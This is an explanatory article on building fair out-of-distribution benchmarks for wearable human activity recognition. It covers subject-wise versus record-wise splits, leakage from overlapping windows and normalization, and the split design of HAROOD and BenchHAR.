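# What a fair out-of-distribution benchmark needs: realistic splits, an extensible design and one evaluation pipeline

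## What an out-of-distribution benchmark measures and what "fair" means

An out-of-distribution benchmark is a standard test of how well machine-learning models work on data gathered under conditions absent from their training. Researchers train a model on data from some people, hospitals or cameras and test it on data from others. They use the scores to predict how well a model will work once deployed and to decide which training methods to adopt.

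Human activity recognition (HAR) badly needs such tests because every new wearer moves a little differently from the people who supplied the training data. HAR models classify what a person is doing, such as walking, sitting or lying down, from sensors in a phone, a watch or a strapped-on unit. These are usually an accelerometer, which records acceleration, and a gyroscope, which records rotation. Software cuts the recording into windows, typically a few seconds long, and the model labels each window separately.

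The difference is easy to see in older adults. In Norway, Ustad, Logacjov and colleagues (2023), in *Validation of an Activity Type Recognition Model Classifying Daily Physical Behavior*, tested a recognizer trained only on healthy young adults on 18 people aged 70 to 95. The participants wore accelerometers on the lower back and thigh as they moved about in and near their homes, and a chest-mounted camera provided the true labels. The recognizer labelled 91% of samples correctly overall, but 87% for the five participants who used a walker or sticks. It labelled more than 20% of lying as sitting, typically when someone had rested their head on the arm of the sofa, and it labelled one participant's walk with a walker as 100 seconds of cycling. When the team added older adults' recordings to the training data and tested each person on a model that had not seen that person's data, accuracy rose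 to 94% overall and 93% for the people with walking aids.

*Assessing the Transferability of Physical Activity Type Detection Models* (Allahbakhshi, Röcke and Weibel, 2021) found a larger drop. On older adults, a model trained only on younger people scored 10 percentage points below one trained on both age groups, and the gap was 16 points on recordings from a looser, "real-life" protocol. The older volunteers were healthy and could run unaided, so frailty does not explain why the drop was bigger than in Norway. The two studies used different sensor positions and lists of activities, and either could be the reason. The size of the drop between younger and older wearers therefore varies from study to study.

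### Domains, shifts and the problem to solve

A domain is a set of data gathered under one condition, such as one person, one sensor position or one hospital. A distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data it is used on. In the Norwegian test, the young adults were the source domains, used for training, and the older adults were the target domain, held out for testing.

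Here, "distribution" means the joint probability distribution over inputs and labels, P(X, Y). It determines which signals occur, how common each activity is, and which signals go with which activity. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (Napoli and Borin, 2026) defines a domain by its inputs, its labels and this distribution. Under this definition, a new user, device, sensor position, environment or recording protocol creates a meaningful new domain. Converting a signal to another unit or normalizing it does not, because this changes the numbers but not the process that generated them.

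Domain generalization is the task of learning from several source domains to predict well on a target domain of which no data is available before testing. Lu, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *HAROOD*, a benchmark for activity recognition, write it as follows. There are S labeled source domains with distributions P¹ to Pˢ, and a target distribution P_T that differs from every one of them. Using source data alone, find the classifier h with the smallest expected error on the target:

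$$\min_h \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_T}\,\big[\,h(x)\neq y\,\big]$$

Here x is a window and y its true activity. The bracket counts 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, so the whole expression is the error rate over an endless supply of target windows. Nobody can compute it during training, because there are no target windows to average over. Empirical risk minimization (ERM), the standard baseline, minimizes something computable instead. It pools the n windows from all the source domains and minimizes the average penalty ℓ for wrong predictions:

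$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(h(x_i),y_i\big)$$

ERM is ordinary training and ignores which domain a window came from. Specialized methods use that information. CORAL, for example, pushes the internal features of different source domains toward the same mean and covariance, and GroupDRO gives more weight to whichever domain currently has the largest error. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020), which introduced the computer-vision benchmark DomainBed, points out that any such method must assume that some statistical regularity holds across training and test domains. If a method assumes the wrong regularity, its training data can't reveal the mistake, because the evidence is in the target domain.

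Several similar problems differ in what target data the method may use. The entries below follow Lu and colleagues' comparison; the wearable examples are illustrations.

| Setting | Target data available | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Domain generalization | None, before or during use | A watch works as shipped on a new wearer |
| Domain adaptation | Target samples during training, usually unlabeled | The maker records new wearers first, then trains on old and new data together |
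| Source-free domain adaptation | Unlabeled target samples and a trained model, but no source data | A clinic adjusts a purchased model to its own patients |
| Test-time adaptation | Test inputs as they arrive | The watch keeps adjusting itself while someone wears it |

A benchmark that ranked all four kinds of method in one list would not separate the benefit of a method from the benefit of the extra data. The strictest setting is also sometimes the only practical one. Lu and colleagues give the example of fall detection, where it would be unethical to make many elderly people fall to collect training examples.

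The set of labels also stays fixed. The survey *Towards Generalizable Human Activity Recognition* (Cai, Guo and colleagues, 2025) lists a "cross-activity" setting, in which the test contains activities missing from training. This setting changes the task as well as the data, so it falls outside domain generalization as Napoli and Borin define it.

### What a benchmark consists of

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025), a philosophical study of what benchmark scores can justify, lists four components of any predictive benchmark: a learning problem, a dataset split into training and evaluation parts, a metric and a public leaderboard. An out-of-distribution benchmark has to specify more, because it splits data between domains and usually compares training methods, which must be rerun under common conditions. In practice it consists of data, splits, methods, a selection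 rule, a score and the code that connects them. HAROOD, for instance, has six public sensor datasets, four kinds of split, sixteen methods, two selection rules, scores by average accuracy and by rank, and one shared codebase.

The selection rule is the least obvious item. Training with different learning rates, batch sizes and stopping points produces many candidate models, and the rule determines which one to use. In ordinary machine learning, researchers choose the model with the highest accuracy on held-back data that resembles the test data. No such data exists in domain generalization, so the most common rule, training-domain validation, uses held-back data from the source domains instead.

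The usual procedure is leave-one-domain-out testing. With four groups of people, A to D, it runs like this:

1. Set group D aside as the target. A, B and C are the sources.
2. Hold back a fifth of the data from each source and train on the rest, once per candidate setting.
3. Keep the candidate with the best accuracy on the held-back fifths. This is in-distribution accuracy.
4. Score that candidate on D. This is out-of-distribution accuracy.
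5. Start again with C as the target, then B, then A, and average the four target scores.

*Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) follows this recipe on DomainBed's datasets and averages the results over three random seeds.

In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) diagnosed motor faults from vibration and sound in four domains, each a different operating condition. ERM scored 42.25%, 83.92%, 76.25% and 77.17% on the four targets, for a mean of 69.90%. No condition had an accuracy near that mean, since three were more than six points above it and in the other the model was wrong more often than right. A model trained on the target domain itself, used as a ceiling, scored above 99.8% in every condition, so the recordings are easy to classify for a model that has learned from the same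 operating condition.

The four scores in the average also come from four different models, each trained on a different set of three domains, so the average measures a training method rather than any one model. A company would ship a model trained on all four domains, which leaves no unseen domain in the benchmark to test it on.

### Two meanings of fair

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz wrote in 2020 that inconsistent datasets, architectures and selection criteria made "fair and realistic comparisons difficult". Fairness and realism are different requirements.

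A benchmark is fair between methods when differences in score come from the methods. Dong and colleagues give all nine of their methods the same data splits, preprocessing, backbone (the network that turns inputs into features), optimizer, batch size and training budget. They try each method with its default settings and ten random alternatives, choose a setting without using the target data, and run it with three seeds. They ask readers to take "fair comparison" to mean only standardized evaluation, and they concede that ten trials can miss a method's best setting and that a shared backbone may suit some methods better than others. They argue that these limitations apply to all methods alike and so cannot have produced the paper's main finding, that specialized methods barely beat ERM.

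That argument is weaker than it sounds, because a specialized method usually adds its own settings to those of ERM, so the same ten trials cover less of its larger search space. Giving every method the same number of trials is possible, but it doesn't guarantee that the limit affects them all equally. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that HAROOD's limit of 20 combinations may put methods that are sensitive to their settings at a disadvantage.

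A benchmark is faithful to use when its score predicts what happens in deployment. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026), which concerns agents built on language models, judges a ranking by how well systems' ranks on the benchmark correlate with their ranks on data outside it. Freiesleben and Zezulka set out the evidence needed at each step from score to deployment. To conclude that a model will do equally well on more data of the same kind, one needs a large test set that is independent of the model and drawn from one distribution. Conclusions about other data require evidence that performance is robust across related datasets. Deciding to deploy requires still more, including evidence that the score reflects usefulness and that the decision rule is fair across subgroups of people.

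Their main example, the image benchmark ImageNet, shows that a benchmark can rank models correctly but misstate how well they perform on new data. When researchers rebuilt its test set by the original recipe, models did 11% to 14% worse on the new images, but their ranking held. The old leaderboard was therefore reliable for choosing between two models, but not for promising a customer a particular error rate.

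A benchmark can have either kind of fairness without the other. In this example, which uses invented numbers, a company wants a recognizer for people over 70 and is choosing between training methods P and Q.

| | Settings tried | Target group | P | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark 1 | 20 for each method | Students | 88% | 91% |
| Benchmark 2 | 1 for P, 20 for Q | People over 70 | 63% | 68% |
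| What the company needs to know | 20 for each method | People over 70 | 72% | 68% |

Benchmark 1 compares the methods fairly, and Q really is better for students. But a company that trusts this benchmark picks Q and gets 68%, when it could have had 72% with P. Benchmark 2 accurately reflects use, so a company that deploys its Q model should expect 68%. But it also leads the company to pick Q, this time because P had one try and Q had twenty.

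Results close to those in Benchmark 1 have occurred with real wearers. *Characterizing the Performance Gap in Human Activity Recognition for Older Adults* (Khayami, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) compares six networks trained with the same optimizer, learning rate and number of passes over the data. The networks were scored by macro F1, which combines precision and recall for each activity and then weights all activities equally. Scores ranged from 75.8% to 81.5% on 14 younger adults and from 34.4% to 57.1% on 13 older adults, and the highest-ranked networks differed between the two groups.

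Each network was trained on members of one dataset and tested on the one person left out, so the older adults' scores come from models trained on other older adults, not on young people. The ranking of the architectures did not carry over between the two datasets. In a direct transfer test, networks trained on a third dataset, scripted lab recordings of students, scored from 38.4% to 60.5% on older adults, again well below their scores on younger people.

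The two groups differed in more than age. The younger adults performed activities on instruction, while the older ones wore a smartwatch through seven days of ordinary life. Leisure walking made up 97% of the activity labelled "walking" in the younger group but 27% in the older group, who also walked dogs and went shopping. Khayami and colleagues say they cannot isolate age as the cause. That hardly matters to someone choosing a network for this use, because a ranking made on scripted recordings of young adults was a poor guide either way.

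### Four requirements, and the gap they answered

Lu and colleagues set out four requirements for a benchmark in sensor-based activity recognition. Domain splits should "reflect realistic distribution shifts", such as new subjects, sensor positions or surroundings. The architecture should be extensible, so that others can easily add datasets, kinds of sensor data and models. The benchmark must support fair comparisons through a unified evaluation pipeline. It should also scale to a growing set of domains, structural variants and methods. They state these requirements in one paragraph, without arguing for them at length.

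Realistic splits help a benchmark reflect how methods will be used. A unified pipeline helps make comparisons between methods fair, and it is the only requirement that Lu and colleagues describe as "fair". Extensibility and scalability don't ensure either by themselves. They overlap, but extensibility is about how much work it takes to add a component, while scalability is about whether the benchmark can still run with many components. HAROOD's own experiments already required training 88,320 networks.

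The case for a common benchmark rests on how earlier methods were tested. Lu and colleagues tabulate ten methods for activity recognition by which of four scenarios each was tested in.

| Method | Year | New person | New position | New dataset | Later time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAG | 2022 | ✓ | ✓ | | |
| DDLearn | 2023 | ✓ | | | |
| DI2SDiff | 2024 | ✓ | | | |
| Diversify | 2024 | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | |
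| ContrastSense | 2024 | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | |
| CrossHAR | 2024 | | | ✓ | |
| CCIL | 2025 | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | |
| CSI-HAR | 2025 | ✓ | | ✓ | |
| DFDCA | 2025 | ✓ | | | |
| STOP | 2025 | | | | ✓ |

Eight of the ten methods were tested on new people, five on a new dataset, four on a new sensor position and one on a later stretch of time. None was tested on all four. Of the 45 possible pairs of methods, 13 have no scenario in common, so the ten papers cannot show which method in those pairs is better. Comparisons within the other 32 pairs are less reliable than the table suggests, because two papers that both test on "new people" may use different datasets, divide the people differently and tune by different rules. Lu and colleagues add that many studies report results only on limited combinations of datasets or in proprietary settings, and that some release no code.

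The table shows only coverage, so it is not evidence that any of the ten methods is worse than claimed. The field also had some standards. DAGHAR, a 2024 benchmark, had already put six smartphone datasets into a common format, though Napoli and Borin note that its evaluation dealt mainly with ERM.

Napoli and Borin also find gaps in HAROOD. It mostly compares training objectives on a few backbones, and it leaves out self-supervised pretraining, in which a network first learns from unlabeled recordings, and recent methods that modify the network itself. They think this matters because the parts of a training pipeline interact, so a component that adds little alone may help much more on a compatible network. Others can fill these gaps without starting a new benchmark only if HAROOD is extensible enough.

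## Matching the split to the deployment: new person, sensor position, device, place or time

A realistic domain split should hold out whatever will be new when people use the model. If a watch will be sold to new users, the test data must come from people who supplied no training data. If the owner may move the sensor from wrist to ankle, the test data must include a position absent from training.

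Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017), in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, argue that tests of medical software must match how it will be used. A program that diagnoses new patients must be tested on people outside its training data. One that forecasts how a known patient will fare must be tested on that patient's later records, and one that will move between clinics must be tested on a clinic it has not seen. By the same reasoning, each use of a wearable needs its own split.

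| What will be new in use | What the test should hold out |
|---|---|
| The wearer | All data from some people |
| The sensor's position, on the same wearer | One position, recorded on another occasion |
| The wearer and the position | Some people and one position together |
| The device | All data from one device model |
| The date | The same people's later recordings |
| The building or surroundings | All data from some places |
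| Nearly everything | A whole dataset |

Which rows apply depends on the product. A hospital that straps its own sensor to the lower back of every patient mainly has to handle new people, the first row. An app that runs on any phone in any pocket has to handle most of the changes at once.

### When the same person is on both sides

The easy alternative is to pool all the windows and assign them at random to training and test sets. Saeb and colleagues call this a record-wise split, as opposed to a subject-wise split, which holds out whole people. They illustrate the danger with four imaginary people and a model that detects Parkinson's disease from walking speed. The two healthy people walk at 1 and 0.4 meters per second, and the two patients at 0.6 and 0.2. Under a subject-wise split, the model misclassifies the slow healthy person and the fast patient and scores about 50%. If ten measurements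 of each person are split at random, the model has already been trained on the same speeds with the correct labels, so it scores 100% by recognizing the four people, without getting any better at detecting the disease.

They then ran both kinds of split on real activity data. Thirty people had carried a smartphone while sitting, standing, lying, walking and using stairs, which gave 10,299 windows of 2.56 seconds. They classified the activities with a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees. They tested it with k-fold cross-validation, which divides the data into k parts and uses each part once as the test set.

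The subject-wise error was 27% with data from two people. With all 30 people, it fell to 9% using two folds and about 7% using 30 folds. The record-wise error stayed at 2% regardless of the number of people or folds. The random, record-wise split therefore made the model look more accurate than it was and hid the benefit of recruiting more than two people.

Saeb and colleagues also simulated data, because they couldn't measure the true error on all future users from real data. Each simulated measurement combined an effect of illness, an effect specific to that person and noise. They compared the subject-wise and record-wise error estimates with the error on ten further simulated people. The subject-wise estimate stayed close to the true error, while the record-wise estimate was far too low. The gap narrowed as the number of people rose from 4 to 32, because individuals became harder to tell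 apart, but it did not close.

Saeb and colleagues reviewed 62 studies that predicted clinical outcomes from phones or wearables and found that 28 used record-wise splits. The median reported error was 5.6% in the record-wise studies and 13.0% in the subject-wise ones. The studies had different tasks, so the split may not explain the whole difference, but the difference is in the expected direction. Other researchers cited both groups of studies about equally often.

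### Neighboring windows

A random split of sensor data has a second leak, which would exist even if everybody moved identically. Software usually cuts a recording into windows that overlap by half, so each window shares its first half with the window before it and its second half with the window after it. Under tenfold cross-validation with random folds, both neighbors of a test window land in the training data about 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9), and the model has then trained on every reading in the test window. At least one neighbor lands there 99% of the time.

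Hammerla and Plötz (2015), in *Let's (not) stick together*, showed that this dependence between adjacent windows biases cross-validation. They proposed meta-segmented cross-validation, which keeps runs of neighboring windows together in one fold. On two datasets, removing the bias significantly lowered scores across a variety of features and classifiers. The effect was largest for long, repetitive activities.

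Overlapping windows raise some classifiers' scores more than others'. *Subject Cross Validation in Human Activity Recognition* (2019) compared separate windows with overlapping ones that started every 200 milliseconds, both under random folds. The overlap raised the F1 scores of a nearest-neighbor classifier and a decision tree by about 10% on average, but barely changed those of two simpler classifiers, naive Bayes and nearest centroid. This is probably because the first two can store individual examples, so near-duplicates in the training data help them, while the simpler two keep only a summary of each activity.

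Holding out whole people prevents both leaks, since all of a person's windows stay together. *Human Activity Recognition Based on Wearable Sensor Data* (2018) makes this point about half-overlapping windows and recommends windows without overlap for any other kind of split. Removing the overlap helps only partly, because five minutes of steady walking still yields sixty separate five-second windows that look much alike.

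*Too Good To Be True* (Tello, Degeler and Lazovik, 2023) lists 18 studies from 2017 to 2023 that used sliding windows with random splits despite the warnings. One of them cut signals from a sensor carpet into three-second windows that started every 0.02 seconds, so each window shared more than 99% of its content with the next. Another, which detected eating from windows without overlap, scored 94.4% with ten random folds and 89% when each person in turn was held out for testing.

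That drop of 5.4 points combines two causes, because the second test both removed the neighboring windows and brought in a new person. Tello and colleagues point out that several of the original papers attributed the whole drop to differences between people. Saeb and colleagues' 2% is ambiguous in the same way, since the windows in their smartphone data overlap by half. Only a third test, like Hammerla and Plötz's, can separate the two causes, because it keeps neighboring windows together while still mixing people across training and test data.

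Window overlap also matters in a domain generalization benchmark. HAROOD tests on held-out people, but it chooses settings on a held-back fifth of the source data, and most of its datasets have half-overlapping windows. If software draws that fifth window by window, 96% of the held-back windows have at least one neighbor in the training part. The out-of-distribution test data still has no overlap with the training data, but the in-distribution accuracy used to choose settings then partly measures memorization. Drawing the fifth by person or by block of time would avoid this.

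### Objections to splitting by person

*Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* (2017), by Little, Varoquaux and colleagues, contains two reviewers' views on a paper by Saeb and colleagues, along with a reply from Saeb and colleagues. One reviewer, Max Little, agreed that complex models can learn to recognize people but denied that splitting by person fixes the problem.

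His main objection is that leaving a person out can break an assumption of standard cross-validation theory, that training and test data follow the same distribution. If each person's measurements cluster around their own values, leaving a person out removes a whole cluster from training. In his example from Parkinson's research, every person's values for one feature differed significantly from everyone else's, while successive measurements of the same person were almost uncorrelated. He argued that a random split of such data breaks no assumption, but a subject-wise split makes the model miss part of the pattern and look worse than it is.

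For a product that strangers will use, the test should measure the effect this objection describes, because a new wearer does bring a cluster that the training data lacked. Saeb and colleagues gave much the same answer, writing that a record-wise split on a small group would let one "diagnose" Parkinson's disease from the length of people's noses. Gaël Varoquaux, the other reviewer, agreed that a method meant for new patients must be tested on new patients. He added that forecasts about known patients should instead be tested on future measurements from the same people.

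Another of Little's points, harder to answer, is that holding out people leaves other confounds in place. If all the healthy volunteers are younger than the ill ones, a model can learn to detect age and still pass a subject-wise test, because the held-out people have the same pattern. The equivalent in activity recognition would be a lab where every volunteer cycles on the same exercise bike. A model that has learned that bike's vibration will do well on each new volunteer but may fail on the road.

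People also differ a lot, and studies recruit few of them, so scores from small groups vary widely. *Out-of-Distribution Representation Learning for Time Series Classification* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the Diversify method and shares two authors with HAROOD, split the nine people in the PAMAP2 dataset into four groups. Ordinary training (ERM) scored 90.0%, 78.1%, 55.8% and 84.4% on the four. The group at 55.8% contains two people, so its score is a poor guide to what a third person should expect.

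Little advised running both record-wise and subject-wise splits and treating a large gap between the scores as a sign that the model relies on identity. This is easy to do and makes the record-wise score a useful diagnostic.

### HAROOD's four splits as built

Lu and colleagues name each of their four scenarios after what changes between training and test. The factors that stay the same matter as much, and readers can work these out from the description of how each scenario was built.

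| Scenario | Data | Domains | Shared by training and test |
|---|---|---|---|
| New person | Six datasets, each separately | Four groups of people (five in UCI-HAR) | Sensors, positions, recording protocol |
| New position | DSADS | Five body positions | The same eight people in the same seconds |
| Later time | PAMAP2, EMG, WESAD | Four quarters of each recording | People, sensors, positions, occasion |
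| New dataset | DSADS, USC-HAD, PAMAP2, UCI-HAR | Four datasets | Six activity labels |

DSADS, USC-HAD, UCI-HAR and PAMAP2 contain recordings of everyday activities and sports. The EMG dataset contains muscle signals recorded during hand gestures, and WESAD covers stress and mood states, so two of the three time tests are not about activities in the usual sense.

**New person.** Lu and colleagues write that they divided the people in each dataset at random, but the groups they list are mostly runs of consecutive participant numbers, such as people 0 and 1, then 2 and 3. Five of the six groupings match those in the 2022 Diversify paper, which explains that the groups were meant to have similar numbers of samples. Whether the groups were random or balanced by sample count, they were not chosen by age, health or build.

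The omission matters because Lu and colleagues introduce the problem with a model trained on young people and then used on older adults. None of HAROOD's splits tests this. In USC-HAD the oldest participant is 49. Xiong, Wang and colleagues, who developed CCIL, one of the methods compared earlier, name age, gender and habits as reasons why people's data differ, and an arbitrary grouping spreads all three across training and test. The cross-person score therefore only measures how well a model does on another volunteer from the same pool. It is probably too optimistic for a product aimed at people like those in the Norwegian study, who were aged 70 to 95. Grouping people by age would be easy wherever a dataset records it, though the groups would be unequal in size.

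**New position.** In DSADS, each person wore five units on the torso, arms and legs, all recording at once. HAROOD splits every five-second window by position into five samples and treats each position as a domain, so every domain contains the same eight people at the same moments. The model is therefore tested on people it has already seen, with the sensor in a new position. In practice, even a known wearer would supply data from a different day than the training data.

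**Later time.** Lu and colleagues sort the windows of a recording by time and cut the sequence into four equal parts. The sensors stay on the same bodies throughout, so the split leaves out changes that occur between sessions, such as a strap fastened a little higher or a sensor that has aged. The setting resembles a device trained on its wearer for part of an afternoon.

Leave-one-domain-out testing also works poorly when the domains are time periods. When the second quarter is the target, the model trains on the first, third and fourth, so some of its training data comes from after the test period. Only the test on the last quarter trains the model solely on earlier data, as a deployed system would be. In their reply to Little, Saeb and colleagues made the same complaint about random splits in forecasting.

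Some quarters may also lack some activities. Lu and colleagues give the number of classes for each scenario but not for each quarter. If a volunteer lies down, walks and then runs, once each, the last quarter might contain all the running and nothing else, leaving no examples of running in the other three quarters for training. The split would then test how a model handles labels missing from its training data, which is outside domain generalization as this field defines it.

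In the time test on EMG gestures, at least about 79% of the test windows showed a gesture that was also in the training data. The best method's published score was 79% with the standard window length, and a network almost never predicts a label that its training data lacked. No similar argument shows this for WESAD, whose participants went through baseline, stress and amusement as separate conditions.

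For the new-dataset split, Lu and colleagues keep the six activities shared by four datasets, take two sensors from the same body position in each, and reduce every window to 50 readings per channel. People, devices, positions, protocols and countries can all change at once. Ordinary training averaged 33.3% accuracy on the 2022 version of this split, compared with 16.7% for random guessing.

Some of the shift may come from how the data is prepared. Windows last five seconds in DSADS, two in USC-HAD and PAMAP2, and 2.56 in UCI-HAR. If each window is reduced to 50 readings, one second of walking takes up 10 readings in DSADS and 25 in USC-HAD, so DSADS walkers would appear to move two and a half times as fast as USC-HAD walkers. Users would not meet that difference, because a product would process all its signals at one rate.

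The text sometimes calls this scenario "cross-device", although the split changes far more than the device. HAROOD has no test that changes only the device.

### Scaling with data from the target

The split also has to survive the steps around it. For EMG and WESAD, HAROOD rescales the signals with this formula:

$$\tilde{x}=\frac{x-\min X}{\max X-\min X}$$

Lu and colleagues take the smallest and largest values "over all samples", and the 2022 paper likewise defines X as containing every x. Taken literally, this definition includes the target domain in X. Tello and colleagues state the usual rule that such values must come from the training data only and then be applied unchanged to the test data.

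Suppose the source signals run from −2 to 2 and a new wearer's run from −4 to 4. Scaling by the sources alone puts the new wearer's signals between −0.5 and 1.5, partly outside the range the network was trained on, as would happen in use. Scaling by everyone puts the new wearer's signals between 0 and 1 and the sources' between 0.25 and 0.75 before training starts, so the target influences the model.

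The leak is small, at most two numbers per signal, and all the methods benefit from it, so it is unlikely to change their ranking much. It does make the score slightly less representative of real use. Scaling each window by its own values avoids the leak because it needs no other data, but it discards the signal's absolute strength, which may help distinguish a slow walk from a brisk one.

### Holding out two things at once: an example

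In DSADS, eight people did each of 19 activities for five minutes, which gives 60 windows per person and activity, or 9,120 in all. Separating the five sensor positions gives 45,600 single-position windows.

HAROOD's position test holds out one sensor position, so 9,120 windows are the target and 36,480 are in the source domains. For each test window, such as five seconds of running recorded by a right-leg sensor, the source domains contain four other recordings of the same person in the same seconds. If a random fifth of the source windows is held back from training, about 3.2 of those four recordings remain in the training part on average, and only about 15 of the 9,120 test windows have none there.

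The test is still hard. Ordinary training averaged 30.6% across the five positions in the 2022 version, against 5.3% for guessing, so a network evidently learns little from arm data that helps it with leg data. But nobody knows how much lower the score would be without the shared moments, which contain the wearer's exact rhythm. The 30.6% also does not apply to a buyer who wears the sensor in a new position, because the network has not been trained on that person's data either.

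Holding out two people and one position together fixes this. The 45,600 windows then fall into four cells.

| | Four training positions | Held-out position |
|---|---|---|
| Six training people | 27,360 windows, used for training | 6,840 windows: known people, new position |
| Two held-out people | 9,120 windows: new people, known positions | 2,280 windows: both new |

The test set has 2,280 windows, 5% of the total, and the training set has 60%. The other 15,960 windows (35%) must be left out of both sets because they come from either a held-out person or the held-out position, so training on them would undo the split.

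A dataset of eight people is small for this split. Each test set contains two people at one position, which is 5% of the windows, while Varoquaux recommends testing on 10% to 20% of the data. Rotating through all four pairs of people and all five positions would test every window once, but it takes 20 targets instead of five. At HAROOD's rate of 60 training runs per target, that is 1,200 runs per method and network, up from 300. Training on fewer people also lowers accuracy. In the 2022 experiments, ordinary training scored 80.3% on new DSADS people with six others in the training set and 51.3% with one.

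The unused 35% is still useful. A single trained model can be scored on all three test cells. Because the two held-out people appear at known and new positions in the same seconds, the difference between the model's scores on them at known and new positions measures the effect of position with the people and movements unchanged. The simultaneous recordings undermine the ordinary position test, but they make this comparison better controlled than any other, provided nobody uses these cells to choose settings.

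### Device and place

Sensors differ between device models, and *Smart devices are different* (2015) set out to measure how much. A split that isolates this difference is hard to build because most collections use one kind of device, so changing the device usually changes the volunteers and the lab too. One exception is a public dataset of phones and watches that several groups have used for tests leaving out one user, one phone model or one individual device. Tello and colleagues describe such a study, but its windows overlapped by two-thirds. Its random-fold scores are inflated because overlapping windows ended up in both the training and test data.

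HAROOD's first requirement mentions new surroundings, but none of its scenarios tests them separately. Place affects sensors worn on the body less than sensors fixed in a room, though floors, stairs and weather do change how people move. The effect is clearest in systems that recognize activity from Wi-Fi. They detect how a body disturbs radio signals, but walls and furniture reflect the same signals, so a model can learn patterns specific to the room along with the movement. A fair test holds out every recording from some rooms.

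Other fields already split by place. WILDS, a collection of ten datasets with realistic shifts, includes photographs of wild animals from fixed cameras, and its test photographs come from camera locations absent from training. Photographs from the same camera share a background, so a random split would let a network associate a species with that background. In medical imaging, Varoquaux describes a study of brain scans from several sites in which his team held out whole sites to test whether its diagnostic markers worked at new ones. As with people and windows, samples that share an incidental feature must stay on the same side of the split.

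### BenchHAR: the same models under several splits

The best evidence on how much each kind of change reduces performance comes from a newer benchmark, *BenchHAR* (Cai, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which pools 14 public datasets covering over 300 people, 13 sensor locations and 11 countries. It cuts the signals into about 258,000 non-overlapping six-second windows, scales each window separately, and keeps eight common activities, such as sitting, walking and jumping, for the tests. The main test divides the datasets into five groups, trains on four and tests on the fifth. The models are first trained on unlabeled data from the training groups, and then a classifier is trained on labeled data from the same groups.

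The best of 192 combinations of method, network and sensor type reached an F1 score of 61.31% on unseen datasets. Cai and colleagues contrast this with scores above 80% in studies that stay within one dataset. The gap of about 19 points is only a rough measure of the shift, since those studies used different models and often different activities.

The second set of tests gives better evidence about causes because it applies the same four methods to different splits of the pooled data. The scores are average F1, in percent.

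| What is new | Trained on | Tested on | Accelerometer only | With gyroscope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Other people | New people | 70.27 | 73.12 |
| Device | Phones and watches | Research sensors | 55.87 | 56.29 |
| Device | Research sensors | Phones and watches | 50.76 | 48.32 |
| Position | Trunk | Upper limb | 49.47 | 52.48 |
| Position | Trunk | Lower limb | 38.30 | 42.96 |
| Position | Upper limb | Trunk | 49.57 | 47.73 |
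| Position | Upper limb | Lower limb | 42.59 | 42.52 |
| Position | Lower limb | Trunk | 44.35 | 47.81 |
| Position | Lower limb | Upper limb | 43.95 | 47.70 |

Testing on new people is by far the mildest change, because the model has already trained on other volunteers from the same 14 collections, with the same devices, positions and instructions. Cai and colleagues conclude that the popular subject-level split may overestimate how robust a model is. That is right for an app that will run on unknown phones. But the subject-level split matches the deployment at the hospital, which straps its own sensor to every patient's lower back, and the scores lower in the table are too pessimistic for that case.

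Cai and colleagues also conclude that data from the limbs transfers better to the trunk than the reverse. Their results support this for the legs but not for the arms. Arm-to-trunk and trunk-to-arm transfer score nearly the same with the accelerometer alone, but trunk-to-arm scores almost five points higher with the gyroscope.

The device rows need care because the data come from 14 separate collections, so a split by device type probably puts whole collections on one side, along with their volunteers and protocols. The position rows have the opposite risk, since a split by position alone would leave the same people on both sides wherever they wore several sensors at once, as in HAROOD.

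### One change at a time, or all together

Changing one factor at a time makes it possible to identify why a model fails. If it does well on new people but badly on a new sensor position, the maker can collect data from more positions or tell users to wear the device on the left wrist. Changing every factor at once gives a more realistic score for an open-ended product, but the maker can't tell from a bad score what to fix. HAROOD's cross-dataset split has this weakness, and the possible change in playback speed makes it worse, since a method might score best by handling a distortion that no user will ever cause.

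The BenchHAR scores suggest that changing more factors does not always make a test harder. Unseen datasets differ in people, devices and protocols, yet the best model still reached 61% on them, while training on one part of the body and testing on another gave 38% to 52%. These figures are not strictly comparable, because the first is the best of many and the others are averages over four methods. A plausible reason for the pattern is that a pool of many datasets probably already contains most of the positions and devices found in an unseen one, whereas a model trained only on the trunk has had no leg data. The number of factors that change is therefore a poor guide to a test's difficulty, which depends on whether the training data covers the target's conditions.

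The split should therefore change as many factors at once as will change when the product is deployed, and the single-factor tests should use the same trained models where the data allow. With 300 people instead of eight, the combined split becomes practical. Holding out a fifth of the people and one of three body regions would leave up to 60 people to test on, depending on how many wore a sensor in that region. BenchHAR's published splits don't include this combination, because they change the person, the position or the device one at a time, and then the whole dataset.

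## Checking that a split contains the shift it names

A split can hold out new people or a new sensor position and still differ little from the training data. Its name only describes how the builders sorted the recordings. To check whether the held-out data differ in a way that matters, the builders can measure how far accuracy falls, compute a distance between the domains, or test whether models that rely on shortcuts do worse on the held-out data.

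### The drop in accuracy needs a reference

Suppose a recognizer trained on students scores 90% on other students and 75% on people over 70. It may have learned patterns from the students' data that don't hold for older people. Or the older people's recordings may be harder for any model to classify, for instance because a slow shuffle looks much like standing still.

Researchers can separate the effect of the shift from the difficulty of the target group by training the same network on people over 70 and testing it on others over 70. If this reference model scores 89%, the shift accounts for 14 of the 15 points lost. If it scores 77%, the shift accounts for two, and the rest of the drop comes from the target group being harder.

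Zhang, He and colleagues (2023) report a reference of this kind in *NICO++*, a benchmark of over 230,000 photographs whose domains are settings such as grass, water or dim light. They trained models on four settings and tested them on two others, then trained a reference model on separate images from those two.

| Target setting | Ordinary training (ERM) | Target-trained reference | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
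| Grass | 82.3% | 90.3% | 8.0 |
| Autumn | 81.9% | 91.2% | 9.3 |
| Rock | 79.8% | 90.0% | 10.2 |
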